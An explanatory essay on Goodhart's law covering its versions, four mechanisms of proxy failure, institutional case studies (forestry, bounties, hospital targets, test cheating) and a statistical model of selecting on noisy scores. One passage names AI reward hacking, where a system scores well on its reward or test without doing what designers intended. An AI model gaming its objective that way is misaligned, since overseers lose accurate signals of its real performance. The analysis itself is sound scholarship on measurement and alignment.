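# Goodhart's Law and the Limits of Engineered Rationality

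## What the claim says and three ways to read it

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people care about once they turn it into a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart stated it in 1975 in a remark about monetary policy. Writers on education, management and artificial intelligence have since used it as a warning to anyone who runs an institution or builds a machine by telling it what to maximise. On a more ambitious reading, the law is a reason to doubt that anyone can build a fully rational artificial agent.

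Suppose a university department wants to hire researchers who find out true and important things. This is its true objective, which is what the people in charge actually want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The hiring committee cannot observe this directly, so it counts each applicant's papers. The count is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. If the committee adopts the rule "appoint the applicant with the most papers in the past five years", it has a formal objective, a goal precise enough for a clerk or a computer program to maximise without knowing any science. Optimisation pressure is how hard a process searches for options that score well. The committee applies little pressure if it uses the count only to break a tie between two finalists, and far more if it advertises worldwide, ranks two thousand applicants by count and appoints the top one. Applicants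 add to the pressure once they learn the rule.

The gap between papers and good science comes partly from limited information and reviewing capacity, not from carelessness. Journals would ideally know before acceptance whether a study will replicate, but nobody has that information yet, and there are only so many reviewers. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* makes both points and adds that any proxy in a competitive system becomes a target for the competitors. Convenience also plays a part. The physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed the h-index, the largest number h such that a scientist has h papers with at least h citations each, and according to *Building less-flawed metrics*, the availability of citation data largely dictated the choice. The same work lists a confused or incoherent goal among the causes of bad metrics. If the members of the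 department want incompatible things from a new colleague, there is no single true objective for a proxy to track, so a better proxy will not help them.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, Goodhart said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In a first-person encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he describes this as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. *What is Goodhart’s Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the law concerns genuine correlations that depend heavily on the institutions of their time, not spurious ones. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes a later version, from a 1984 text of Goodhart's, as "that regularity will collapse", without "tend to". Much of the dispute over the law's generality concerns those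 two words.

The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *‘Improving ratings’* (Strathern, 1997) is about the spread of audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary of open scholarship, records that the remark itself concerned examination performance. Her wording is about the information a measure provides. If every student crams for the test, an examiner learns less from the marks about who understands the material, but the students don't necessarily understand less than they did before.

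Campbell's law, from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, goes further. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes it as saying that "the more any quantitative social indicator is used for social decision-making", the more it attracts "corruption pressures", and the more apt it becomes "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's problem grows with the indicator's use, whereas Strathern says that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Goodhart and Strathern hold that a regularity or a measure loses its value, and Campbell adds that the activity being measured gets worse. This harsher outcome, in which pursuing the proxy further lowers the true objective, is called proxy failure. For example, a department's publication count may no longer separate strong researchers from weak ones, even though the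 research is as good as ever. But the staff could also start skipping replications to save time, which would make the research worse.

Economists often compare Goodhart's law with the Lucas critique, Robert Lucas's argument that people change their behaviour when policy rules change, so patterns observed under the old rules mislead those designing new ones. Goodhart considers his law rather more general. He notes in the encyclopedia entry that authorities that have set a target often want to show they have met it, so they may change their own conduct or overlook manipulation by others. For example, the head of department who reports a rising paper count to the dean has little reason to examine the papers closely.

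### Four mechanisms

All three wordings describe an outcome but not its cause. Manheim and Garrabrant use a small model to distinguish four mechanisms. In it, a regulator cares about a goal G but can act only on a metric M, and admits only states of the world in which M reaches a threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the metric equals the goal plus a random error. Selecting for a high metric then selects for both a high goal value and a lucky error, so the winners are predictably worse than their scores. The applicant with the longest list of papers is probably good, but probably also had some luck with reviewers. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four types and hold that it is unavoidable with an inexact metric. The effect is mild in their simple model, where states above a high threshold still have a higher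 expected goal value than states in general.

Extremal Goodhart arises when selection moves into a range where nobody has checked the relationship between the proxy and the goal. The number of papers someone publishes may track quality among people who publish two to ten a year, and still be useless for judging someone who lists eighty. This can happen because the model is too simple. An analyst might fit a straight line to a relationship that curves only slightly within the observed range, then select far outside that range, where the curvature dominates. It can also happen because the relationship itself changes. Wind speed varies with height in one way below the top of the atmospheric boundary layer and in a different way above it, so a rule that is correct at low altitudes fails higher up.

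Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. A planner who builds many windmills where a model predicts strong wind will change the wind. A department that pays editors to turn every abandoned draft into a submission raises its submission count without improving its research. Even a regulator who understands the system perfectly can break the old relationship by acting on it.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. For example, applicants who know the hiring rule split one study into four papers. In the standard illustration, which Manheim and Garrabrant repeat with some doubt about its history, British officials in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The regulator creates the incentive in that case, but in a variant that Manheim and Garrabrant treat separately, the other party already wants something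 and arranges matters so that the regulator's selection delivers it. In both cases, the adversary works through the other mechanisms by making the noise worse, pushing the system to extremes, or tampering with causes.

These mechanisms need different remedies. Data from the extreme range help against extremal failures, and knowledge of causes helps against causal ones, but neither altogether removes the noise behind regressional ones. Only the regressional mechanism is labelled "cannot be avoided", and in the simple model it does the least harm. Anyone who argues that Goodhart effects are unavoidable, and that pursuing a proxy therefore ends badly, is relying on the regressional mechanism for the first claim and a more harmful one for the second.

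### Rational by whose objective

In this debate, the standard meaning of "fully rational" is that an agent maximises expected utility. The agent has one fixed utility function, which gives every outcome a number. For each option, it multiplies the number of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then chooses the option with the largest total. Suppose one job applicant is certain to be worth 60, and another has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 160 and a 70 per cent chance of being worth 20. The second applicant's total is 48 plus 14, or 62, so the agent hires the second applicant despite the 70 per cent chance of a worse result. The spread of outcomes makes no difference unless the utility numbers already reflect it.

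*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes this account of choice, subjective expected utility, as the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence. The theory rests on a theorem that derives an agent's utility function from the consistency of its preferences. It is called "subjective" because both the utilities and the probabilities belong to the particular agent. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) defines its rational agent by a utility function over histories of interaction, a model of the environment and a discount on the future. That definition has no term for the wishes of whoever built the agent.

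Goodhart's law concerns how the objective people wrote down relates to the one they have. A perfectly rational agent can pursue the written objective and still fail to achieve what people want, because rationality concerns only how an agent's choices relate to its own objective. Suppose the department hands its hiring to a perfect maximiser whose utility is the number of papers per year. The agent appoints people who publish fragments, lets slow and careful researchers go, and perhaps founds a journal that accepts everything. These choices leave the department worse off, even though each is the best one available under the agent's utility function.

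So Goodhart's law does not by itself show that rational agents are impossible. If anything, the examples usually given for the law suggest the opposite, since a proxy comes under pressure only when something pursues it effectively.

### The delegation, competence and coherence claims

The delegation claim is that an agent that maximises a formal objective will not serve those who wrote the objective. Of the claims, it is the closest to what Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell had in mind, and it can hold even if the agent is perfectly rational. Evidence for it has to track both the proxy and an independent measure of the true objective as optimisation pressure rises. Institutional records sometimes include both, and training experiments can be designed to measure them. Mathematical results can show which kinds of gap between proxy and goal are dangerous. Evidence against the claim would be a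 range of cases in which the true objective keeps improving under heavy pressure, or a practical method of writing objectives that achieve this.

According to the competence claim, an agent in a messy world will fail even by its own objective, because it must reason through simplified models and estimates. The claim depends on whether the agent does badly on the score it is trying to raise, regardless of what its designers want. Reward hacking, in which an AI system scores well on its reward or test without doing what its designers intended, therefore supports the delegation claim but counts against the competence claim.

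Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, draw a similar distinction for machine learning. One gap lies between what developers want and the objective they specify, and another between that objective and what the trained model does. They give the name Objective Satisfaction Assumption to the belief that the second gap is zero, and argue that it never is in practice. A trained model's shortfall against the best possible model is the sum of three errors:

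- approximation error, because a finite model cannot represent every function;
- estimation error, because the model learns from a sample and not from the whole range of situations it will meet;
- optimisation error, because training stops short of the best solution.

None of these can be negative, so a single one above zero makes the assumption false. The argument is sound, but it does not establish much about competence, because a classifier that mislabels one image in a million also violates the assumption. The important questions are how large the error is and how it behaves on unfamiliar inputs. Maier and colleagues give a more telling example, a vision model that has learned to associate insects with foliage and fails when the insects appear against other backgrounds. An observer could call this a failure to recognise insects, which fits the competence claim, or equally a success at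 recognising foliage, an objective nobody intended, which makes it look more like a problem of delegation.

According to the coherence claim, agents that work in the real world will not come to pursue one fixed, consistent objective. The relevant evidence is whether a system's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes across many situations, and whether that fit improves or worsens as systems become more capable. Arguments about what training and competition select for are also relevant. A designer's disappointment or a low score is not direct evidence for or against the claim.

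A critic of rational machines cannot hold all three claims at full strength about the same system. The danger in the delegation claim comes from an agent that maximises well. If a strong form of the competence claim holds, such agents are rarer or weaker than the danger requires, and if the coherence claim holds, the agent may have no fixed objective to maximise. The critic can still hold all three as possibilities about different systems.

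### How general is "general"

The claim that Goodhart's law is a general limit can mean that proxies always fail under pressure, that they fail by default when the pressure is strong, or that they are at risk of failing wherever people use them.

"Always" is the easiest to test, because one counterexample refutes it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) gives definitions that allow for one. It writes the goal as the proxy plus a discrepancy, G = M + ξ, considers only cases where the proxy exceeds some level m, and lets m rise towards the proxy's maximum. In the strong case, the expected goal, E[G | M > m], approaches its minimum. In the weak case, the proxy and goal cease to be correlated, and further pressure on the proxy need not advance the goal. If the correlation survives, there is no Goodhart effect. In the benign case, the correlation also fades to zero, but the expected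 goal rises to its maximum. Suppose every applicant with more than thirty papers is about as good as researchers get. Within that group, the committee can no longer learn anything from the count, so Strathern's sentence is true of it, but the committee still gets the colleagues it wanted. The definitions alone cannot show how common such cases are, but they do show that a proxy can lose all its value as a measure without any harm to the goal. Someone who wants Goodhart's law to rule out rational agents needs "always" in the competence claim or the coherence claim, but Goodhart himself wrote only "tend to", even about the proxies he was discussing.

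Maier and colleagues defend the middle position. They argue that under strong optimisation the strong case "plausibly represents the default", because the gap between intent and behaviour is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimisation. Part of this is an argument from ignorance, because without a mathematical description of the gap, developers cannot tell a harmless one from one that leads to collapse. That is a good reason for caution, but a weaker reason to believe that collapse is the usual outcome. Whether it is depends on how narrow the favourable conditions are and what gaps in actual systems look like.

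The mildest position appears in the subtitle of *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023), which calls proxy failure "an inherent risk in goal-oriented systems". A risk can be inherent and still seldom do much damage, so even a hundred departments that had hired well by publication count for thirty years would not refute this position. It is safe to assert but hard to use, because a designer who accepts it still needs to know how much pressure a given proxy can withstand and whether anyone has a reason to game it.

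## Plans and targets in human institutions

Governments ran large organisations on written targets long before anyone built a machine to pursue them, and some left records of both the proxy and the true objective. Many of the best-known stories describe only the proxy, and at least one probably never happened.

### German scientific forestry

In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony realised they were running short of wood. Foresters had been dividing each forest into as many equal plots as there were years in the assumed growth cycle, and cutting one plot a year. But their maps were poor and the valuable large trees were unevenly distributed, so equal plots brought in unequal revenue. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James C. Scott, describes what the foresters did instead.

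Johann Gottlieb Beckmann counted the trees of each size in a carefully surveyed sample plot. His assistants walked through it abreast with nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and tagged every tree with the matching nail. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so Beckmann could subtract the leftovers to get the number of trees in each class. He had chosen a representative plot, so foresters could scale the count up to the whole forest and apply assumed prices to get the revenue. Mathematicians later calculated the volume of saleable wood in a standard tree, the *Normalbaum*, of each size, and checked their results against real trees. With tables of these volumes and a few field tests, a forester could closely estimate a forest's stock, growth and yield. The aim was to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", which is close to a formal objective.

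The foresters had so far only described the forest, but they then changed it to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce and Scotch pine replaced the old forest, about three quarters of which had been broadleaved. A crew with little training could now work from a few rules, and the logs were uniform in size and easy to sell. Peasants lost the grazing, food, raw materials and medicines that the old forest had given them, none of which appeared in the tables.

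Scott calls what the foresters gained legibility. A forest or a population is legible when central officials can identify, count and manage its parts without relying on local people to interpret it. Permanent surnames, land registers and standard weights made taxpayers and conscripts legible, as the nails and tables had made trees legible.

The first crop of spruce, which could take eighty years to mature, reversed the decline in the domestic wood supply and raised the return on forest land. Forestry schools across Europe and the United States taught the German method. The problems became obvious only after the second planting. Scott quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 per cent of its production over two or three generations. The first crop had apparently grown so well because it drew on soil that the mixed forest had built up. By removing litter and dead wood, the foresters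 had thinned that soil and driven out many of the insects, birds and mammals that helped to renew it. Trees of one age and species were also more likely to fall together in a storm, and they fed the pests that specialised in them. The foresters put up nesting boxes and had schoolchildren tend transplanted ant colonies, but they kept planting a single species of conifer.

The peasants' loss and the fall in yield bear on different claims. The crown wanted revenue from timber and got it. It had not asked the foresters to serve the peasants, so the peasants' loss was not a failure of delegation. The fall in yield, however, was a failure by the foresters' own objective, caused by a model that left out the soil. This makes the German forest one of the few institutional histories that support the competence claim. The support is modest, because the estimate compares later spruce with earlier spruce,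 not with the overcut mixed forests that had worried officials. The second crop may still have produced more wood than the old system would have, and planting spruce was a good choice for a forester who cared mainly about the next eighty years.

### Practical knowledge and prices

Scott blames such failures on plans that leave out *mētis*, a Greek word he uses for knowledge that comes only from practical experience. He illustrates its importance with the work-to-rule strike, in which workers can almost halt production by following every written rule exactly and doing nothing more. This works because the factory depends on improvisations that nobody has written down. A formal scheme needs these informal practices but cannot create them. If it ignores or suppresses them, Scott argues, it fails the people it was supposed to help and eventually its designers as well.

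The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a related argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if a planner knew everyone's preferences, all the available resources and every method of production, but no planner ever does. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, and belongs to whoever is on the spot. Sending it to the centre as statistics doesn't solve the problem, because a statistician has to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

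Hayek's alternative is the price system. Suppose a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin. Either way the price rises, and users of tin elsewhere use less of it without needing to know why. People who make substitutes respond in turn. Each acts on local knowledge and the price. Even with a perfect statement of what the public wants, Hayek's planner would choose badly for lack of information, so this too is an argument about competence.

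But a price is also a proxy, and Scott is wary of it. He writes that markets reduce quality to quantity just as bureaucracies do, and he refuses to treat his book as a case for Hayek's unfettered markets. The editorial introduction to *Excerpt from Seeing Like a State* notes his effort to distance himself from Hayek and Ludwig von Mises, but holds that he corroborates their view of central planning anyway. On the forest, Scott has the stronger argument. He points out that the state foresters reasoned almost identically to a commercial owner, and that profits from the first crop discouraged a return to mixed forest. A private landowner facing the same timber prices would have had the same reason to plant spruce.

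Scott's history also simplifies the events. Foresters were seldom as rigid in the woods as in their manuals, and he acknowledges that storms, terrain and peasants gathering firewood kept them from fully carrying out the plan. He says that the word *Waldsterben*, forest death, entered German to describe the worst cases of decline. The word is weak evidence against Beckmann's successors, because it became common in the early 1980s, in a debate largely about air pollution.

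A bigger difficulty is that Scott chose schemes that had failed, because he wanted to explain why grand schemes fail. His cases, of which the forest is unusually detailed, show how a plan can go wrong but not how often plans do. Scott acknowledges that simplified records also made public-health measures and poor relief possible. He wrote a study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the American regional development programme, but cut it to save space. He argues that a full-scale disaster requires four things together: administrative simplification, an overconfident faith in scientific planning, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. He considers simplification alone an ordinary tool of government. The stronger thesis that no formal model can capture an open-ended world needs a separate argument.

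### Rats, cobras and nails

Three short stories turn up in almost every discussion of Goodhart's law, and they are not equally reliable.

In 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared bubonic plague and paid rat catchers for each dead rat they delivered. Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* gives a count of 20,112 rats for 21 June alone. John and colleagues write that the piles of corpses became a nuisance, so officials began paying for tails instead and offered the general public one cent for each. People noticed live rats without tails, which catchers may have released to breed, and some residents started rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their rats. The historian Michael G. Vann, who brought the episode to light, calls it "a story of the supposedly powerless outsmarting the powerful" in Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled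 the French in 1902*. Vann and Clarke published it as a graphic history with a selection of primary sources.

The surviving records are incomplete, and nobody counted the living rats, so there are no figures for the outcome the officials actually wanted. The tailless rats and the rat farms are good evidence that people gamed the bounty, but we can only guess whether it raised or lowered the number of rats in the sewers, and by how much.

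The story of the cobra bounty is much more doubtful. In the usual version, set in Delhi, people bred cobras for the bounty and released them when the payments ended. The Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson* draws on documents from other parts of India. In 1872 the Madras government offered two annas for every venomous snake. Its officers counted 74 dead snakes that March and 425,057 the following March, and over the full year they paid £15,728 for more than 1.25 million. In May 1873 the government halved the reward and restricted it to cobras. A newspaper reported an allegation that people had been breeding cobras, but added that the uncultivated land held so many snakes that there seemed to be no limit to how many anyone could catch.

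In 1877 the Bombay government took up the rumour, arguing against higher rewards because they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes, but it cited no case of this. Ten years later it asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the rumour. The society's secretary replied that breeding for the reward was "highly improbable" and that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in captivity. He suspected that the rumour came from people who picked up snakes' eggs and kept them until they hatched, to see whether the young were venomous. Sir Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the India Office and a supporter of bounties, wrote in 1891 that venomous snakes took too long to grow for breeding to pay.

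Friends of Snakes Society is a snake-rescue group with a cause to promote, but it quotes documents with their dates, and it found no contemporary record of a breeding operation and no prosecution. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) also finds little evidence for the story. The missing records don't prove that nobody bred snakes for money, but without them the story can't serve as evidence for a general law. The Bombay resolution also shows that officials can be too ready to believe in Goodhart's law, since they used an unverified prediction of gaming as a reason not to raise a reward meant to save lives.

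A joke about Soviet nail factories describes a real problem with production quotas. When planners set a factory's quota by number, it makes millions of tiny, useless nails; when they change the quota to weight, it makes one gigantic nail. John and colleagues call the anecdote apocryphal. A cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil* shows the gigantic nail hanging from a crane. In a less absurd version from 1957, a factory on the Volga makes only small nails under one quota and only large ones under the next. There is better evidence that quotas distorted production. In *The Soviet Economic System* (1977), the economist Alec Nove called it notorious that Soviet sheet steel was too heavy and thick because of quotas like these. Soviet managers also reported nonexistent output, often enough that the practice had its own name, *pripiski*.

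### British money targets

Goodhart's own evidence came from the Bank of England, where he worked as an economist. In 1971 the Bank gave up its ceilings on bank lending and planned to steer the growth of money through interest rates. Its economists had used earlier data to fit equations linking how much money people held to incomes and interest rates. After the reform, banks competed much harder for deposits, and the broad money supply grew far faster than the equations predicted. Goodhart based his 1975 remark about collapsing regularities on this failure. Britain had no published money target at the time and adopted its first in 1976.

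The best-known British targets came in 1980, when Margaret Thatcher's government set out to reduce inflation by slowing the growth of sterling M3, a broad measure of money that consisted mainly of bank deposits. The target for the first year was growth of 7 to 11 per cent, but actual growth was closer to 20 per cent. Part of the excess came from banks undoing their earlier gaming. Since 1973 the Bank of England had intermittently penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, and the banks had responded by arranging loans in forms that did not count. When the penalties ended in June 1980, the banks moved the lending back onto their own books, and the measured money supply jumped.

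The government nevertheless achieved its stated objective of lower inflation, which fell from a peak of about 22 per cent in 1980 to below 5 per cent in 1983, but unemployment rose to around three million. It abandoned sterling M3 later in the decade. Strathern's sentence fits this case well, because sterling M3 had stopped being a good guide to anything the government cared about. This was not proxy failure in the harsher sense, because ministers never managed to push the proxy where they wanted it and inflation did not get worse. We cannot tell how much the target itself contributed from one country's experience during a recession, with a strong pound and extensive financial deregulation.

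### Hospital waiting times

English hospitals are a better test because researchers had a comparison group. From about 2000, the government set maximum waiting times, published star ratings for hospitals and made clear that managers of failing hospitals could lose their jobs. Critics called the regime "targets and terror". The government lowered the limit for planned operations in steps, from eighteen months to six by the end of 2005, and recorded waits fell steeply.

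In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood argue that government by targets assumes that the measured part of performance can stand for the whole and that nobody will game the measure. They found evidence against both assumptions. Ambulance services were supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and at some services the recorded times bunched just below eight minutes and then dropped off sharply, a pattern that real journeys do not produce. Emergency departments had to see and discharge or admit patients within four hours, and some left patients waiting in ambulances outside to delay the start of the four hours. At Bristol Eye Hospital, managers met the target for new appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and an estimated 25 or more patients lost some of their vision over two years.

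The eye hospital is a full case of proxy failure because the harm was measured independently. But Bevan and Hood conclude only that nobody knew how much of the improvement in waiting times was genuine, because the government had not audited the figures properly.

*Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (2010), by Carol Propper, Matt Sutton and colleagues, compares the change in English waiting times with the change in Scottish ones over the same years to isolate the effect of targets. Scotland had a similar tax-funded health service but did not adopt the English regime of published ratings and sanctions. The comparison cancels out anything that affected both countries equally, but England had also increased health spending, which could have reduced waits without any targets. The researchers therefore also checked whether English hospitals under more pressure from the targets responded more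 strongly, after accounting for differences in resources.

The researchers found that the targets reduced waiting times. They also looked directly for the harms Goodhart's law predicts, and found that hospitals did not achieve the reduction by neglecting less closely monitored work or by sending patients home in worse health.

The comparison assumes that English and Scottish waits would have moved in parallel without the targets. It also relies on the outcomes that hospitals record, which are themselves proxies. And an average can hide a few terrible cases. Robert Francis's public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire hospital (2013) found that managers preoccupied with targets and finances had tolerated appalling care for years. Despite these limits, the main result holds for planned operations. Strong pressure to improve a crude measure gave patients much of what they wanted, probably because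 a shorter wait was a large part of it. Recorded ambulance response times are easier to alter and less closely tied to what patients want.

### Test scores in Chicago

Chicago's schools raised the stakes on a standardised test in 1996. Pupils with low scores could be held back a year, and schools with too many low scores went on probation. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt used the answer sheets to look for teachers who had changed their pupils' answers.

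Jacob and Levitt's method for detecting cheating by teachers combines two signs. One is a class whose scores jump in one year and fall back the next, which is suspicious because pupils mostly keep what they have really learned. The other is an unusual pattern of answers, such as a block of identical responses from many pupils, especially on hard questions that those pupils would normally get wrong. An honest class may show one sign by chance, but if no teachers cheated, the two would seldom occur together, so the excess of classes with both gives an estimate of cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimate that cheating occurs in at least 4 to 5 per cent of elementary classrooms a year. The figure is a minimum because the method misses teachers who cheat subtly. Cheating became more common where the incentives were stronger.

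The school district then let them check their results by retesting more than a hundred classes under supervision. These included suspected cheaters, a random group, and classes that appeared to have good teachers because they had large gains but no suspicious answers. The suspected classes lost most of their gains while the classes with apparently good teachers kept theirs, which is a more direct confirmation than most studies of gaming have.

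With cheating in about 5 per cent of classrooms, the main question is why scores rose in the rest. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior* (2005), Jacob compared results on the high-stakes test with those on a separate state examination that carried few consequences. Maths and reading scores on the high-stakes test rose sharply, faster than in comparable cities, but younger pupils showed no matching improvement on the state examination. Much of the gain came from greater effort and from skills specific to the test. Teachers also put more pupils into special education and spent less time on science and social studies.

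Like Scotland in the hospital study, the second examination was not subject to the incentive, so it gives some view of the true objective. It shows that the proxy rose while the objective stayed about the same for younger pupils. This is the milder outcome that Strathern described, since the children had not become worse at reading.

### A general account of proxy failure

John and colleagues try to explain cases like these with a single theory, which they also apply to addiction and peacocks' tails. In their basic scheme, a regulator with a goal uses a proxy to decide which agents to reward or select. They call any divergence between the proxy and the goal "proxy failure", so the term covers far milder cases than those in which the intended outcome itself gets worse. Sterling M3 and the Chicago scores would both count as proxy failures.

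They give three reasons why a regulator can rarely do without a proxy. It cannot observe most goals directly, a limit they describe using Scott's term "legibility". It cannot predict every consequence of what its agents might do. And it has to choose between options, which requires ranking them consistently and so, in effect, giving each a single score. The third reason is the most relevant to rational machines, because it applies even to a regulator with excellent information. A hospital regulator may know a great deal about two managers, but it must still rank them if it has only one job to give.

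John and colleagues argue that a proxy comes under pressure to diverge from its goal when agents gain or lose by the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer several routes to a high score. Some actions advance both the proxy and the goal, as when a surgeon operates sooner. Others advance only the goal, like a follow-up appointment at the eye hospital, or only the proxy, like a false entry in an ambulance log. Rewarding the proxy draws effort towards actions that advance only the proxy, often at the expense of those that advance only the goal, a shift economists have modelled formally. John and colleagues add that actions serving only the proxy are often easier, so agents looking for efficient ways to score tend to find them. This can happen without anyone intending harm, and random variation followed by selection can produce the same result.

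John and colleagues describe the idea that complexity makes this more likely as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing. They also say that pressure does not guarantee failure. It may be hard to raise a proxy without achieving the goal. A proxy may also inflate but remain informative, as grades can if good students still get better ones. Or the regulator may face a constraint of its own. A company that pays its sales staff by the number of telephone calls may get many short, useless calls, but if profits suffer enough, managers have to change the scheme or the company goes bankrupt. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade because the constraint at the top passes down through every level.

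From this they infer that proxy failure is probably more important in economies without markets, and they illustrate this with the Soviet nails, which are thin support for a comparative claim. Their table of examples also includes the cobra effect, citing the economist Horst Siebert, whose 2001 book established the story in economics. The theory does not need either story, and they do say that profit can be a poor guide to public welfare. But the English hospital study counts against any simple contrast between markets and bureaucracies, since a government achieved its goal there with a target and no threat of bankruptcy. Pressure from voters angry about waiting lists may have partly taken the place of that threat.

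John and colleagues also describe a "proxy treadmill", in which agents find an easier way to raise the proxy, the regulator demands more of it or adds new criteria, and the agents adapt again. They see this in academic metrics, where people find new ways to manipulate each new index. Leaving the treadmill can hurt those who do it alone. Princeton University tried to halt grade inflation, but other universities did not follow, and Princeton eventually gave up the policy.

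*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with some twenty commentaries. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, objects that the account is not fully general, and proposes that proxy failure is a feature of every adaptive control system. Whether a proxy counts as failing then depends on how wide a view the observer takes. The German forest fits this well, since the spruce was a success for the treasury in 1850, a disaster for the peasants, and a disappointment for a forester planting the second crop. John and colleagues had already said that a claim of failure makes sense only relative to a particular goal, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. But Pernu's version makes the theory broader and less informative, because a phenomenon found in every control system cannot explain why one hospital target worked and another led to people losing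 their sight.

Higgins, Gillett and colleagues (2024) argue that legibility and fidelity can conflict in psychology, so that a measure that is easier to read may track its object less faithfully. For example, a short questionnaire gives every researcher a score to compare but may leave out most of what a long interview would reveal. If this trade-off is common, a regulator who simplifies a target so that staff can understand it may also be making it worse. In *Proxy failures in practice*, Kapeller, Pühringer and colleagues (2024) add cases from the sociology of science and think that the concept of proxy failure can sharpen applied research.

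In *Teleonomy, legibility, and diversity*, their reply to the commentaries, Braganza, John and colleagues (2024) take the range of responses as confirmation that the scattered cases share one core phenomenon, and suggest a new field called "proxynomics". Recognition by scholars from many disciplines is a reason to take the pattern seriously, but it falls short of confirming it, because people who are asked for examples of a pattern will usually supply them, and few will write in about a target that worked. The hospital and school studies are more informative because they were designed so that they could have found either result, and their results differed.

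### When people adopt the measure

In all these cases, the people under the target could still tell it apart from what they cared about. The Hanoi rat farmers, for example, did not think the tails themselves benefited the public. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes what happens when people lose this distinction. A person starts with rich and subtle values, enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and lets that version take over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up caring about steps, or a researcher enters philosophy out of curiosity and comes to care about journal rankings.

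Nguyen objects partly because a metric made for a large institution has to be the same for everyone, so a person who adopts it gives up the chance to adjust their values to their own life. Adopting the metric may also feel like an improvement, because clear goals are satisfying and progress towards them is easy to see. Value capture differs from gaming, where an agent exploits a gap between the proxy and somebody else's objective. In value capture, the gap closes because the person's own objective changes to match the proxy.

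Goodhart effects are hard to measure once people have adopted the target as their own goal. A university that surveys its staff after twenty years of publication targets may find that most of them approve of the targets. Without a record of what the staff wanted at the start, it can't tell whether the targets fit their original goals or changed them.

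## What happens when the highest-scoring option is chosen

Whoever picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score has a large error in its favour. A mathematical model can therefore produce Goodhart effects even if it leaves out the way people in institutions game their targets and change their minds about what they want.

Let M = G + ξ, where M is an option's score on the proxy, G is its true value, and ξ (xi) is the error. A positive ξ means the score is too high. Papers on the subject differ on the sign of ξ. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* introduces its model with G = M + ξ but proves its results for M = G + ξ, and everything below uses the second form.

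### A thousand applicants

Suppose the hiring committee has 1,000 applicants, and their true values and the errors in their scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the top score averages 1.41 × 3.24, or about 4.6. True values and errors vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of any given score. The top scorer's true value therefore averages about 2.3, while the highest true value in the pool averages about 3.2.

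A committee that takes the score at face value will find the winner 2.3 points worse than expected. It still does far better than by drawing lots, which gives an average true value of 0. It gets about 71 per cent of the true value a perfect judge would get, and in this model that share equals the correlation between score and true value, however many people apply. With a million applicants, the top score averages 6.9 and the winner's true value 3.4, so the extra optimisation pressure makes the score more misleading but still improves the appointment.

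This is the regressional mechanism, and it fits Strathern's sentence well. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across the whole pool, but only about 0.3 among applicants in the top 1 per cent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation tends to zero as selection becomes stricter, though extremely slowly. The case is benign because the expected true value still keeps rising.

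### Errors with heavy tails

Normally distributed errors are light-tailed, so very large ones are extremely rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as x grows, so a single extreme value can exceed all the others put together. Financial returns are a standard example.

If the 1,000 applicants' true values are still normally distributed but the errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with two degrees of freedom, most errors still look ordinary. Half of them lie within 0.82 of zero, compared with 0.67 for the normal errors. But about one in 200 is greater than 10, which almost never happens with normal errors. The top score is now typically around 27, and the winner's true value averages about 0.1.

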